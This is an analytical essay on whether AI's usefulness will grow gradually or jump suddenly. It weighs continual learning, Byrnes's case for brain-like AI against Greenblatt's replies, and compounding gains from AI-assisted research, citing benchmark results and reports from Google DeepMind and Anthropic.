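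He did not explain why the diminishing returns he had described in December would matter less. The two views are compatible if a small advantage in quality wins many customers, who then find it hard to switch. That would determine which company profits from continual learning, but its usefulness to customers in general could still rise gradually.

The cost of computing could also spread the benefits out over time. If learning a firm's business requires a separate copy of all the weights, that copy runs efficiently only when the firm gives it many tasks at once. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, Patel estimated that the most efficient number is more than 2,400 simultaneous tasks. Someone running one task at a time might use computing power less than a hundredth as efficiently. Large firms would then have AI that learned from them well before most individuals could afford it. If a small set of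 extra weights were enough, this delay would mostly disappear.

In a comment on the June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Greenblatt argued that AI already learns in roughly the way people do, but less well. People at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust. Developers can train a model with rewards in the same way, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt said both weaknesses were shrinking, which suggests that learning on the job will improve gradually.

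Greenblatt also described how more efficient learning could produce an enormous jump. He estimated the computing in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected companies to soon use 10²⁷ in a training run, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model learned as much from each operation as the best people do, it would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He expected AI to automate AI research before models learned that efficiently.

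### How well do current systems learn?

Some narrow forms of continual learning already save money. Factories often can't keep all their old sensor data, so a model that predicts when machines need maintenance has to learn about new products without forgetting earlier ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. This is a useful intermediate form of continual learning, although predicting maintenance is a much smaller problem than learning a profession.

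Progress on general systems for continual learning has been slower than some people hoped. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Google had published two promising designs by then. Titans adds a small memory network that changes when something surprising happens, and Nested Learning uses layers that change at different speeds. But the largest model built with Nested Learning had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 had in 2019. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made a model forget a little less. In August 2026, Patel still described real continual learning as something to come.

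*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well agents with frozen weights perform when they can save notes and reusable skills. It has 120 tasks based on professional work, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next, and can revise a failed submission once after feedback. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

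Those percentages understate how well the agent did on the work it attempted, because a task ends at the first failure. The agent passed 286 of the 600 assignments and finished 28 tasks. It failed once in each of the other 92 tasks, so it attempted 378 assignments and passed 76% of them. That is good enough to help many employers, but not for an agent to work alone on a long project.

The exam doesn't fully separate learning from general ability, since an assignment may be too hard for an agent no matter what it remembers. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to isolate learning by using tasks that share a hidden pattern. A model can't know the pattern from its training, so its scores should improve only if it learns from earlier tasks.

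If continual learning were about to make AI much more useful, agents would start to do much better on such tests with their saved experience than without it. Employers would see agents do their hundredth job better than their first. AI companies would probably also spend less on teaching models to use particular programs, such as Excel, before release. Patel argued in December that this spending makes little sense if models will soon learn such things on the job. The jump could come without these signs only if a company skipped the crude versions of continual learning or kept them secret.

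### A different kind of AI

In June 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued that AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little research in between. He expects somebody to discover a learning method like the one the human brain uses. He does not expect language models to become superhuman, however much developers add to them.

The brain shows that such a method exists. Byrnes thinks the method's core must be fairly simple, because people have only about 25,000 genes to specify the brain and the rest of the body. Like Yudkowsky, he adds that one brain design has handled tasks ranging from farming to building rockets.

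He guessed that once brain-like AI did anything impressive, it would need at most about 30 more person-years of research to become superhuman at nearly everything. Fifteen people could do that in two years. He also thought that one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train an AI with human-level ability. His best guess was that superhuman AI would appear before anyone had put weaker versions of it to work.

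Byrnes expects the earlier versions of a brain-like system to be useless because it would have to build its own understanding from the beginning. Language models, by contrast, became useful early because they imitate human writing. A model trained on thousands of legal letters can draft a passable one long before it could work out for itself how to practise law. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he says, but making it far better than any human then takes very little.

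The success of language models makes the early stages of any rival less valuable. Suppose language models can do the easiest 60 of 100 kinds of office work. Customers would have no reason to buy a brain-like system that could do the easiest 10, 30 or 50. If it then reached 90, it would suddenly be worth a great deal.

But those customers would have been using language models all along, so the kinds of work AI could do for them would rise from 60 to 90 rather than from zero. Byrnes's argument therefore implies only that one line of research could be nearly useless until late, not AI as a whole.

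### Would early versions work at greater scale?

Greenblatt replied that brain-like AI would probably first work at enormous computing scale, because early versions would be inefficient and a large company could compensate with far more computing power. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

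Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime's worth of computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. Suppose the first workable version of a brain-like method needs a thousand times as much computing, and researchers then make it ten times as efficient every year.

| Year | Computing needed, in human lifetimes | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $200 million |
| 1 | 100 | $20 million |
| 2 | 10 | $2 million |
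| 3 | 1 | $200,000 |

Several AI companies could afford the $200 million version three years before a small group could train the same system for $200,000. They could also train weaker systems before year zero and sell any that did something language models could not. As with the army's fast guns, the expensive version would come into use early because the potential reward is large.

Byrnes asked what could possibly hold a brain-like system back for years once it was doing impressive things. Greenblatt answered that making a system efficient takes time. He said a guide to the core of a modern language model might fit in 30 pages, but researchers still needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's models. Byrnes argued in 2026 that people exaggerate this long series of improvements, and that much of it came from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing.

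Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about whether developers could combine the two kinds of AI. Greenblatt expected developers to mix an early brain-like method with imitation, which would make the method useful sooner. Byrnes thought imitation would interfere with learning, just as a person who automatically repeats what others say learns less than one who asks what they mean.

Another commenter pointed out that every stage in the brain's evolution had worked, so the brain's method might consist of 20 separate inventions that are each useful. Byrnes accepted that brain-like AI might work badly before it worked well, but he thought the bad versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do. Engineers copying the brain might also add its parts in a different order from evolution and leave an essential one until last.

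Greenblatt's reply assumes that more computing power can make up for a crude method. This has often been true of neural networks, which is a good reason to expect weaker versions to be useful. But if the method did nothing at any scale until researchers found its last missing part, spending $200 million would achieve no more than spending $200,000.

### Byrnes and the progress of 2026

In February 2026 Byrnes said he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do, although he had never made a firm prediction about it. He also withdrew his earlier claim that they would plateau. He noted that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and said he now expected language models to keep improving in some ways but never match people in others.

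He still thought language models would struggle when new ideas had to build on other new ideas missing from their training data. If he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he expected to use it better than Claude Code could. He also did not think that millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would invent science and technology there, as people did on Earth.

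The mathematical results later in the year make this position harder to hold. In 2025 Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem whose answer might be simple in hindsight but had stayed hidden despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, Alpöge proved it while working with Claude models. Language models can evidently help find ideas that people had missed for more than 150 years.

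One proof doesn't show that a model can develop a new field over many years, which is closer to what Byrnes had in mind. But developers can train each model on the previous model's discoveries. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, Byrnes left open whether this would work. If it did, he argued, the learning would come from the program that gathers data and retrains the model, not from imitation. The source of the learning matters to his theory of intelligence, but customers would benefit either way.

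Byrnes expects little warning. He thinks the method might earn some money in robotics or succeed in small demonstrations while most people ignore it. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a small example of learning outside language models, a system that lets a robot adjust its plans when, for instance, an object weighs less than expected. Results like this are common in AI research and are weak evidence about whether superhuman AI is close.

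A much stronger sign would be a system that learned language or a trade from about as much experience as a child gets, without first training on human writing. If Greenblatt is right, there should also be expensive systems of a new kind that beat language models at a few valuable jobs. The absence of such systems would count against Greenblatt's account only if brain-like AI later arrived anyway. Until then, their absence is no evidence for Byrnes, because they would also be absent if nobody were close to discovering his method.

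### When do research gains compound?

Usefulness could also jump if AI speeds up AI research, because each improvement would help researchers make the next one sooner. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the gains from this feedback can grow or fade.

Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI capability takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes more work than the last.

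| Extra work needed for each new doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

When the extra work is only 20%, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Any number of doublings would fit into five years, so a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would eventually have to slow them. When the extra work is 80%, progress slows even with AI's help.

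At 50%, progress is perfectly steady even though AI does more for research every year. Without that help, the fifth doubling would take about five years instead of one. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that AI contributes little to research.

Gains can also fade because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a laboratory's research time, and running experiments and deciding what to try take the rest. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, research speeds up by 56%. Even if coding took no time, research would speed up by only 67%. To speed it up further, AI has to choose better experiments or shorten them.

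Feedback could also make continual learning arrive sooner. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, said in the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had an even chance of learning on the job by the end of 2028. That is about four years earlier than Patel's date, because the commenter expected AI to have sped up AI research by then. Even in that scenario, the ability arrives in stages. Developers first retrain a model every week on data that includes its recent work, and later every day.

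Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability, which people had been trying to do for most of a century. Mathematical results from 2026 weaken this objection, since models without continual learning solved problems that people had failed to solve for even longer. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas a new learning method has to work in practice.

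*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a way to test AI agents on this kind of practical research. The agents propose ways to improve a machine-learning model, write and run the code, and choose their best solution within a fixed budget. They work through a series of problems, so researchers can see whether earlier projects change how an agent starts, what it explores and how well it does.

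### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% had made up 12% of all research work, and AI had done them instantly, research would have been about 14% faster. AI presumably also saved time on many of the changes that involved a person, but each still had to wait for someone's attention.

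Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Both statements could be true. AI might have become essential to progress that would otherwise have slowed, as in the 50% row of the table. AI's contribution might also have grown after the company collected the October figures. But an executive has reasons to make the company's research sound exciting, and "a major factor" is too vague to compare with a measured trend. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, while the interview mainly shows that one of the laboratory's leaders thinks AI is helping.

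Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect, since METR tentatively credited AI with most of a doubling in the company's pace of progress. The difference between the two laboratories may be real, or it may come from how each measured progress. Neither result shows that the gains are compounding, which would require each speed-up to lead to another.

Someone inside a laboratory should be able to see this happening. The time between equal improvements would get shorter several times in a row, even if the company was not adding computing power or staff any faster. People would be needed for a shrinking share of the work, both in choosing experiments and in writing code. Outsiders would see better models arrive at shorter intervals if companies kept releasing them.

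Customers could still experience continuous progress as a jump if companies held models back, as OpenAI did for some months with GPT-4. Patel noted that Anthropic had reportedly used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it to the public. The time horizons that METR measures have been growing about tenfold a year, so they roughly double during a four-month delay. If research ran ten times as fast, they would grow more than 2,000-fold in the same period. Patel expects continual learning to push companies to shorten such delays, because a model that learns from its users would fall behind while it had no users.
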